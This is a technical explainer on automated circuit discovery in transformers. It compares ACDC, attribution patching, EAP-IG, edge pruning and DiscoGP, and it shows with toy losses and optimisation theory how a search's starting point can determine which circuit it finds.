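# How the starting point of a circuit search shapes the mechanism it reports

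## What is a circuit, and how is one searched for?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts of the network that produce its outputs and working out what each part contributes. An ordinary evaluation records only the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its modern form to a 2020 research programme in which Chris Olah and colleagues described networks as meaningful features joined into circuits.

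A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that produces a given behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers found the first circuits through slow manual work, disabling one part of a network at a time and watching the output. Since 2023, programs have done much of this searching, and each program's starting point can affect the circuit it finds.

### The transformer as a graph

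A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards, but much circuit research still uses it because there are so many earlier results to compare against. Each of the model's twelve layers has twelve attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately.

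These components share a running total, the residual stream. Each one takes the current total as its input, computes something, and adds the result back in. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this out so that every earlier contribution is visible. If $y_0$ is the encoded input text and $y_j$ the output of component $j$, then component $i$ computes

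$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} y_j\Big).$$

Because the input to component $i$ is a sum, each term can be treated as a separate connection, or edge, $j \to i$. Intervening on this edge changes only what component $i$ receives from component $j$, while every other component still receives $j$'s output unaltered.

An attention head uses its input to compute queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what it carries over from them. Researchers usually give each of the three its own set of incoming edges. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Of these, 31,320 end at attention heads, 1,014 at MLPs and 157 at the output. Any subset of the edges is a candidate circuit, so there are $2^{32{,}491}$ candidates, too many for any search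 to try them all.

### Ablation, faithfulness and overlap

The usual test case is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network receives a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers often measure success by the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". They also prepare a corrupted version of each prompt, for instance by changing the second "John" to "Sally", so that the prompt no longer favors either of the first two names.

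To find out whether an edge matters, a researcher ablates it, which means replacing what it carries with something uninformative. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value that the same edge carries on the corrupted prompt (an interchange ablation). In the interchange version, let $i_e$ be 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for one outside it, and let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the current run and on the corrupted run. The input to component $v$ then becomes

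$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u .$$

Researchers disagree about which replacement to use, and the choice may change which circuit a search recovers, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer interchange, arguing that zeros and averages push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object that the corrupted value retains too much information from the original. On IOI, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between an edge's values on the original and corrupted prompts, where 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction. They therefore ablate with zeros.

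That figure is a weaker criticism than it seems, because a corrupted prompt is designed to differ only slightly from its original. Their vectors should therefore be nearly identical, and the small difference between them contains the information that determines the answer. But Yu and colleagues are right that an interchange circuit explains only how the network handles that difference, while the ablated edges still supply everything else about the sentence.

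Faithfulness is how closely the network's behavior matches the original when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Researchers measure it by task accuracy, logit difference, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two agree. The whole network is perfectly faithful to itself, so a useful circuit must also be sparse, meaning that it leaves out most of the edges. Bhaskar and colleagues combine the two requirements by searching, among all circuits that leave out at least a given share of the edges, for the one whose output diverges least from the full network's.

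Comparing two circuits takes a further measure, their overlap, or intersection over union (IoU). Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, compute it from the edge sets $E_A$ and $E_B$ as

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}.$$

Two circuits of 400 edges that share 200 have an IoU of 200/600, or one third. Two random circuits of that size in GPT-2 small would share about five edges, for an IoU below 0.01. Hanna and colleagues found that high overlap with a circuit humans found earlier can be misleading evidence that a search works. Two of their methods found circuits that shared many components with known ones, but one method's circuits were clearly more faithful on several tasks.

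### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, copies what a patient human would do. It begins with the full graph $G$ as its working circuit $H$ and sorts the components from the output back to the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges in turn, replaces one edge's value with the corrupted one, runs the network, and measures the KL divergence from the original output. Edge $e$ goes for good if

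$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise the edge stays. When every component has had its turn, what remains of $H$ is the circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68.

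ACDC starts with the complete network and an order in which to visit the edges, and it uses no scores or random numbers. The order matters because ACDC tests each edge on the network left by the earlier steps. If two edges carry the same information and either would be enough, removing the first one visited does no damage, because the second still carries that information. Removing the second would then do damage, so ACDC keeps it. If the order were reversed, ACDC would keep the other edge. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting of the algorithm, and report one case in which it changed their results.

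The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so the damage from thousands of harmless-looking removals could add up.

The main practical drawback is time, because every edge needs its own run of the network. On 200 IOI examples, Bhaskar and colleagues timed ACDC at 18,783 seconds, a little over five hours.

### EAP and EAP-IG: scoring every edge from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) took 21 seconds on the same examples. Its inventors, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of each ablation instead of carrying it out. Let $L$ be the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, and let $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ be what an edge carries on the original and corrupted prompts. The edge's attribution score is

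$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor series. It multiplies the change on the edge by the gradient, which is how steeply the output responds to small changes there. Two forward passes through the network give the values needed to compute the changes on all the edges, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The researcher then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$.

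EAP starts from the original prompt running through the intact network and takes all its gradients there. Each score therefore estimates the effect of removing one edge while keeping all the others, although a finished circuit leaves out nearly all of them.

The estimates are also rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the scores only weakly matched the true effects of ablation ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. Even so, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC overall, which they call surprising. They also point out that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard, which may partly explain the result.

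A gradient taken at a single point can also be zero for an edge that matters a great deal. If the output is flat around the original prompt but falls sharply further away, EAP gives the edge a score near zero. With KL divergence as the measure, the method fails completely. The intact network's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so every gradient at that point is zero.

Hanna and colleagues repaired this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for judging which inputs matter to a network. They take gradients at several points on the straight line between the two prompts and average them. With $z$ and $z'$ the encoded original and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

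$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}.$$

They use $m = 5$, so the network runs on blends that are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent original. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The search now starts from a path instead of a single point, and a different corrupted prompt would give a different path. Both methods output a fixed ranking of edges, and neither later revises an edge's score based on which other edges made it into the circuit.

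### Edge pruning and DiscoGP: learning a mask

In mask learning, whether one edge is kept can depend on the others. Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the network's weights and assign every edge a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its normal value $y_j$, at 0 it carries the corrupted value $\tilde{y}_j$, and in between it carries the blend $z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j$. Gradient descent can then adjust all 32,491 numbers together, which it could not do with yes-or-no choices.

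The danger is that training settles on thousands of half-open edges, which are neither in the circuit nor out of it. Edge pruning discourages this with noise. At every training step it draws a fresh random number $u$, uniform between 0 and 1 (short of the very ends), for each edge and computes

$$s = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\Big), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big),$$

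where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $1/\beta$ is fixed at 2/3. The only thing training changes is $\log\alpha$, one value per edge. Stretching $s$ by 1.2 and then clipping it makes exact zeros and ones possible. At $\log\alpha = 0$ an edge is fully closed in about 3 per cent of draws and fully open in another 3 per cent; at $\log\alpha = -4$ it is fully closed in about 92 per cent. An edge that the behaviour needs must hold up under this constant flickering, and training pushes its $\log\alpha$ up until it rarely closes.

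What training minimizes is a fidelity loss plus a sparsity term:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{network}\,\|\,\text{circuit}) + \lambda_1 (t - \rho) + \lambda_2 (t-\rho)^2 .$$

Here $\rho$ is the current share of closed edges, and $t$ is a target that rises steadily over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Training adjusts the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to increase the penalty rather than reduce it, so $\rho$ cannot stay far from $t$ for long. A second mask switches off whole components. Without it, Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching high sparsity. At the end, they round every mask value to 0 or 1.

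On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, edge pruning found a circuit as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. It took 2,756 seconds on the 200 examples. Its starting point is the set of initial $\log\alpha$ values, which Bhaskar and colleagues draw at random, and different draws do not lead to identical circuits.

DiscoGP, from Yu and colleagues, works on the same principle but sets ablated edges to zero, so that the circuit has to do the task entirely by itself. Chen and colleagues call a subgraph that passes this stricter test a sheaf. Each edge has a learnable number $l_i$, and its mask comes from

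$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{l_i - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{T}\right),$$

with $U_1$ and $U_2$ random between 0 and 1 and $T$ a temperature that controls how sharp the choice is. The noise follows the same distribution as the $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$ in edge pruning. DiscoGP rounds $s_i$ to 0 or 1 at once, during training, and computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened. Its loss has three terms:

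$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The faithfulness term falls as the circuit assigns more probability to the full network's answer. Edge pruning's KL term covers the entire vocabulary, and Yu and colleagues argue that this penalizes a circuit for differences unrelated to the task. The completeness term pushes the rest of the network, with the circuit removed, toward chance performance. The sparsity term is the average of $\sigma(l_i)$. DiscoGP can mask individual weights as well as edges. Like edge pruning, it starts from an initial mask, which is set by the initial values of $l_i$.

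DiscoGP's edge-only circuit for IOI kept 2.97 per cent of the edges and got every test prompt right under zero ablation. An ACDC circuit of similar size got 51.6 per cent right, where guessing between the two names would get 50. The comparison disadvantages ACDC, because its circuit was found under one kind of ablation and tested under another. But it shows that calling a circuit "faithful" means little unless one knows what values replace the missing edges.

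### The MIB benchmark and current practice

All of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, and for some time each new one came with its own evaluation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, set up a common test on four tasks, IOI among them, and four language models of up to eight billion parameters. They begin from a faithfulness ratio,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

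where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full network, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the network with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the network. So that no single choice of size decides the result, they take circuits $C_k$ that keep a share $k$ of the edges, at ten sizes from 0.1 per cent to the whole network, and compute two areas:

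$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk .$$

A higher CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out edges that hinder the correct answer may outperform the full network. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) measures how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the full network's behaviour, including its mistakes, and is best at 0.

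*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly identifying harmful edges, because including them in its circuits lowers $f$. Both scores also give little weight to small circuits. The integral runs evenly over $k$, so circuits with more than half the edges account for half of the score, and those with under 1 per cent account for a hundredth of it. Randomly chosen edges get a CMD of about 0.75, as one would expect if they recovered nothing until half the network was restored.

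The version of EAP-IG described above, which blends the inputs, had the best average on both scores. A variant that blends internal activations was competitive, as were plain EAP and a mask-learning method named uniform gradient sampling. Exact ablation of every edge, which EAP approximates, did not reliably score best. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, a newer model. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they could run it on too few examples. They also note that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Their baselines included neither edge pruning nor DiscoGP, so the ranking does not show how those two compare with EAP-IG.

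Recent work still uses the benchmark and the older searches. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the benchmark's CMD score to test a newer attribution method on Llama 3.1. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits with ACDC, Chen and colleagues ran all the main families of search on GPT-2, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech models.

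Researchers have also begun to chain the methods together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest built on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods. An entry by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) got the highest CPR scores. It included edge pruning with a warm start, in which the mask began from EAP-IG scores instead of random values. This is appealing because the scores take very little compute and the slower search can correct them. But CPR and CMD measure only how a circuit behaves, and a circuit can behave well whether training selected its edges or left them where the scores had put them. Good results on these metrics therefore leave open whether the circuit reflects the network or the initial scores.

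## Why can the starting point decide where a search ends?

Edge pruning and DiscoGP both learn a mask by gradient descent. At each step they change the mask slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This direction depends only on the slope of the loss at the current mask, so better masks further away don't affect it. Whether the starting point matters therefore depends on the shape of the loss.

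### Convex and nonconvex losses

A loss is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For any masks $x$ and $y$, and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$L\big(t x + (1-t)y\big) \le t\,L(x) + (1-t)\,L(y).$$

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl. If the loss is lower at some distant point, moving straight towards that point lowers it from the first step, so gradient descent cannot get stuck higher up. The starting point affects how long the descent takes and, if the bottom is flat, where on the bottom it stops.

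A nonconvex loss can have several hollows, and the bottom of each is a local minimum. A local minimum is called spurious if there is a deeper hollow elsewhere. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, give the standard conditions that at a local minimum the gradient is zero and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has no negative eigenvalue, so the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction. At a saddle point the gradient is also zero, but the loss curves downward in at least one direction, as the ground does on either side of a mountain pass. Mask values cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a local minimum can also lie at one of these limits, with the loss still sloping down towards values the mask cannot take.

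The basin of a local minimum is the set of starting points from which the search ends at that minimum. Near the boundary between two basins, a tiny change in the starting point can change which minimum the search reaches.

### Two edges that do the same job

Suppose that two edges carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. Let their masks be $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let the loss be

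$$L = \big((1-z_1)(1-z_2)\big)^2 + c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 .$$

The squared product is the fidelity loss. It is 0 if either edge is fully open and 1 if both are closed. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the prices of keeping each edge open, and they stand in for the sparsity term. With both prices at 0.1, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1} = -2(1-z_1)(1-z_2)^2 + 0.1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_2} = -2(1-z_1)^2(1-z_2) + 0.1 .$$

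If edge 2 is closed, the slope for $z_1$ reaches zero at $z_1 = 0.95$. The slope for $z_2$ at that point is $+0.095$, so opening edge 2 would raise the loss. The point $(0.95, 0)$ is therefore a local minimum, with a loss of $0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975$. By symmetry, $(0, 0.95)$ is another, with the same loss. The loss halfway between them is higher, at 0.171, so the loss is not convex.

Away from the limits, both slopes are zero at only one point, where $z_1 = z_2$ and $2(1-z_1)^3 = 0.1$. This point is about $(0.63, 0.63)$, and the loss there is 0.145. It is a saddle point because the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0.81 along the diagonal and one of $-0.27$ across it. The loss rises if the two masks increase or decrease together and falls if one increases while the other decreases.

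When gradient descent takes very small steps, the gap between the masks changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(z_1 - z_2) = 2(1-z_1)(1-z_2)\,(z_1 - z_2).$$

The factor in front of the gap is positive as long as both masks are below 1, so any gap grows. From $(0.5, 0.4)$, a step of size 0.1 leads to $(0.526, 0.420)$, and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.106. Both masks rise at first because neither edge is open enough to perform the task alone. As edge 1 opens further, edge 2 has less to add, until its penalty outweighs its benefit and $z_2$ falls to 0. An initial gap of 0.001 would have led to the same result, but later. The finished circuit contains edge 1 and leaves out edge 2 only because of the starting point.

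With equal prices this does little harm, since the two circuits are equally good. Now let edge 2 cost 0.12, perhaps because it works only with the help of another edge upstream. The minima are then $(0.95, 0)$, with a loss of 0.0975, and $(0, 0.94)$, with a loss of 0.116. A search ought to keep edge 1, but it does so only from some starting points:

| Start $(z_1, z_2)$ | End | Loss |
|---|---|---|
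| $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.95,\ 0)$ | 0.0975 |
| $(0.5,\ 0.6)$ | $(0,\ 0.94)$ | 0.116 |
| $(0.9,\ 1.0)$ | $(0.95,\ 0)$ | 0.0975 |

From $(0.5, 0.5)$, $z_1$ initially rises at a rate of 0.15 and $z_2$ at 0.13, so edge 1, which has the smaller penalty, takes the lead. From $(0.5, 0.6)$, the initial rates are 0.06 and 0.08, so edge 2 extends its lead despite its larger penalty. If $z_1$ starts at 0.5, a lead of slightly over 0.06 for edge 2 is enough to produce the worse circuit. But a lead of 0.1 doesn't change the outcome from $(0.9, 1.0)$, because the fidelity loss is almost flat there and the difference in penalties shrinks the lead before the fidelity loss can widen it.

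EAP takes its gradients at $(1, 1)$, the intact network. Apart from its sign, an edge's EAP score is the slope of the output measure with respect to that edge's mask at this point. Setting $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ in the formulas makes the fidelity part of both slopes exactly zero, so EAP would score both edges at zero, although closing both destroys the behaviour. Ablating each edge separately would not help, because the other edge would preserve the behaviour. The nearest equivalent of EAP-IG here is to average the fidelity slopes along the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. This gives both edges a score of size 1/2, which shows that they matter but does not rank them. Scores in a real network would rarely tie exactly, but a small difference could easily come from the choice of prompts, and a search that started from the scores could then enlarge it.

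Edge pruning also adds noise at every step, but averaging over this noise leaves both basins in place. In the extreme case, edge $i$ is fully open with probability $p_i$ and fully closed otherwise. The average fidelity loss is then $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Adding the penalties for open edges gives a total loss with minima at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where it equals the penalty for the one open edge. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.12, gradient descent on this average ends at the worse minimum whenever $p_2$ starts more than 0.02 above $p_1$. Individual random draws can still push a search into the other basin if it starts near the boundary.

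### Spurious minima in small networks

Spurious minima also occur in simple problems that, unlike the two-edge loss, were not designed to have them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks that add up the outputs of $k$ neurons, each computing $\max(0, w \cdot x)$ for its own weight vector $w$. The target outputs came from another network of exactly this form, whose weight vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to one another. Inputs were Gaussian, and the loss was the expected squared error. A solution with zero loss therefore exists, but Safran and Shamir proved that the loss also has spurious minima for every $k$ from 6 to 20.

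For their proof, they ran ordinary gradient descent until it had almost stopped at a point where the loss was well above zero. They then used exact computer arithmetic to bound the gradient, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the third derivatives at that point. Together, these bounds guarantee that a true local minimum lies very close to it.

Gradient descent was run from 1,000 random starts at each size $k$. It ended in a spurious minimum in 0.3 per cent of runs at $k = 6$, 34.6 per cent at $k = 10$ and 94 per cent at $k = 20$. Random starts therefore don't by themselves prevent a search from getting stuck, because the bad basins can fill most of the space from which the starts are drawn.

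Adding neurons made runs much less likely to get stuck. When the target had 19 neurons, 93.4 per cent of runs with 19 neurons got stuck, compared with 49.1 per cent of runs with 20. No run got stuck when the network had at least two more neurons than the target, in tests of up to 20 neurons in total. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of this by proving that, for several families of symmetric spurious minima, adding one or two neurons turns the minima into saddles.

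It is not clear that mask learning can benefit in the same way. The number of masks depends on the network under study, and the sparsity term penalizes the use of spare edges. In the two-edge example, a third interchangeable edge would leave the existing minima where they are and add a third. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split a network's activations into features, have a related problem, as Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*.)

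### Losses on which the start does no harm

Local search can succeed from any starting point even when the loss is nonconvex. Matrix completion, for example, fills in the missing entries of a large table, such as customers' film ratings, by assuming that a few hidden factors explain all the entries. The table is then a product $M = UV^{\top}$ of two thin matrices. The loss is nonconvex in $U$ and $V$, but Ge and colleagues prove that every local minimum gives the correct table and that every saddle has a direction in which the loss curves downward. Simple local search therefore finds the correct table from an arbitrary start in polynomial time, with high probability. Two runs may still end with different $U$ and $V$, because rotating both in the same way leaves their product unchanged.

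These guarantees require that enough entries of the table are visible, at random positions, and that the information is not concentrated in a few rows or columns. In the related problem of matrix sensing, which recovers a matrix from weighted sums of its entries, the measurements must preserve the squared size of every low-rank matrix to within 5 per cent. The proofs also rely on the loss being quadratic in $M$, so that the nonconvexity comes only from splitting $M$ into two factors.

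Other results apply much more generally but guarantee less. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) considers any twice continuously differentiable loss where every saddle has a direction in which the loss curves downward. From a random start and with a small constant step, gradient descent then almost surely reaches a local minimum, unless the loss falls without limit. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to cases where points of zero gradient form continuous sets. Both results hold because the starting points that lead to a saddle have zero volume. In the two-edge example with equal prices, these points form the diagonal, a line with no area.

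*Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) cautions that a search may take a long time to reach a minimum, even if it eventually does. If one mask in the two-edge example starts near 0.5 and the other starts a millionth higher, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 needs roughly 400 steps before the gap between them reaches 0.1.

Mask learning meets few of these conditions. The masks' effects pass through layers of attention and MLPs before the fidelity loss compares the network's outputs, so the loss is not quadratic in the masks or in any simple product of them. Edge pruning clips its masks at 0 and 1, which breaks the smoothness requirement, although averaging over the noise restores some smoothness. It also changes its loss during training by raising the sparsity target. DiscoGP rounds its masks during training, so it does not follow the exact gradient of its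 loss.

A warm start is also deterministic. If two redundant edges had the same penalty and the same attribution score, a warm start would give their masks exactly the same value, and only noise in training would separate them.

Even if all the conditions held, avoiding saddles would not guarantee that mask learning reaches the same result from every start. The two-edge search can end at either of two local minima, and the theorems do not rule out either one. The theory also does not prove that the start has a large effect on a real network, which must be tested by experiment.

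### How the size of the start selects a solution

The start can also matter when there are no bad minima. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyzed a problem with infinitely many perfect solutions and worked out which one gradient descent finds. Their model predicts $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$, as in ordinary linear regression, but each coefficient comes from two trainable weights, $\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2$. Both weights begin at $\alpha w_{0,i}$, where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale of the start and the values $w_{0,i}$ set its shape, or the relative sizes of the weights. Because the two weights start equal, every $\beta_i$ begins at zero whatever the scale and shape.

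When gradient descent with infinitely small steps fits the data perfectly, the solution it reaches has the smallest value of a certain penalty among all perfect solutions. At the two extremes of scale, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i |\beta_i| \quad (\alpha \to 0), \qquad\qquad \sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{w_{0,i}^2} \quad (\alpha \to \infty).$$

Small starting weights favour solutions that use few inputs, while large ones lead to solutions that use many inputs and make it easier to use those whose weights started large.

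An example with one data point shows the difference. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the target is 2, so any coefficients with $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2$ fit perfectly. A very small start leads to $(1, 0)$, which uses only the first input. A very large start with equal weights for both inputs leads to $(0.8, 0.4)$. If the start is very large but the second input's weights begin twice as large as the first's, the result is $(0.5, 1)$, which gives the second input the larger coefficient. All three solutions have zero loss, so the effect of the starting point can't be detected from the loss. In the limit of a very small start, the relative sizes of the starting weights have no influence, and the result is $(1, 0)$ in both cases.

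Woodworth and colleagues show that in this model, $\alpha$ may need to be exponentially small to come close to the small-$\alpha$ extreme, while a moderately large $\alpha$ already comes close to the opposite one. In deeper versions of the model, $\alpha$ doesn't need to be nearly as small. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the usual starting scales were near the boundary between the two regimes.

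The theorem concerns a linear model with squared loss. It does not cover masks, which have no direct counterpart to $\alpha$. But it suggests a useful distinction for warm starts between the shape that attribution scores supply and how strongly the researcher applies that shape to the initial mask.

In mask learning, strong starting values persist because their gradients are weak. Both methods pass their trainable numbers through a sigmoid, whose slope is 0.25 at 0 but only about 0.018 at 4 or $-4$. A mask that starts at 4 or $-4$ therefore gets a gradient about fourteen times weaker than one that starts at 0, though optimizers that rescale gradients can make up for some of that. In edge pruning, clipping weakens the gradient further. At $\log\alpha = -4$, 92 per cent of draws close an edge fully, and in those draws the edge gets no gradient from the fidelity loss. If the edge stayed at that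 value for all 3,000 training steps, only about 240 of them would provide any evidence that it was useful.

Longer training may weaken the influence of the starting point. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that, in classification, even a model with arbitrarily large initial weights reaches the solution that small initial weights favour if training continues indefinitely. A search that stops after a fixed number of steps isn't guaranteed to reach that solution.

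### The smallest circuit is hard to find from any start

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show why a search that ignores local slopes and finds the best circuit is unlikely to work in general. They treat each neuron of a multilayer perceptron as a unit, and call a set of neurons sufficient if it reproduces the network's output with all the others removed. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

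Finding a circuit that works on every possible input belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder still. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Counting the sufficient circuits is intractable too, so a researcher who has found one cannot in general work out how many others there are.

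These are worst-case results for multilayer perceptrons, and trained transformers might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that a search can efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, though its other neurons may be unnecessary. They argue that ACDC is well suited to finding such circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems.

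Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, fill in the steps between this weak standard and the smallest possible circuit. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, and subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it. It is cardinally minimal if no smaller working circuit exists anywhere in the network. They illustrate the differences with a toy network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

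$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0 .$$

The network combines all six components with exclusive or ($\oplus$), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$.

Component $v_1$ computes this output alone, so $\{v_1\}$ is the smallest circuit. The pair $\{v_2, v_4\}$ also computes it and is subset-minimal, but shares no component with $\{v_1\}$. A greedy search that starts with all six components and removes one at a time finds neither circuit. It can remove $v_6$, but removing any other single component after that changes the output. The search therefore ends with five components, whatever order it follows. This is the discrete counterpart of a local minimum, because no further single removal preserves the output, but removing the four components other than $v_1$ together would.

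The search gets stuck in the toy network partly because adding a component to a working circuit can break it. If additions never did this, a property called monotonicity, a locally minimal circuit would also be subset-minimal. Hadad and colleagues identify monotonicity as the basis for stronger guarantees, but it can fail in language models, where some edges work against the correct answer. Monotonicity also would not make the result unique. The two-edge example is monotonic, and ACDC would still keep whichever edge it visited second. How common such alternatives are in real models is a separate question from whether a search can find them.

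### The model's start and the search's start

So far the network's weights have been fixed, and only the search has had a starting point. But the network also came from gradient descent on a nonconvex loss, starting from random weights, and those initial weights can determine which circuit it learns.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with induction heads. An induction head circuit continues a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" it predicts "B". It needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records, at each position, the token just before it. The later head uses this record to find the position right after the previous "A" and copies the token there. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can build the circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3.

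Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such transformers on a task that only an induction circuit can solve. They restricted training to seven directions in weight space, each corresponding to one step of one of the three circuits. The directions for the matching steps of two circuits, the one in layers 1 and 2 and the one in layers 2 and 3, started at random strengths between 0 and 0.6. The other five started at zero. After training, the researchers tested each circuit with everything else removed and recorded which one predicted best.

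The initial strengths determined which circuit formed. On a map of the two strengths, the region that led to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 had sharp boundaries with the other two regions, so a slight change in the initial weights could produce a model with a different mechanism. The boundary between the other two regions was more gradual. Musat and colleagues think this is because the circuits in those two regions use the head in layer 1 for the same purpose, and so partly support each other during training.

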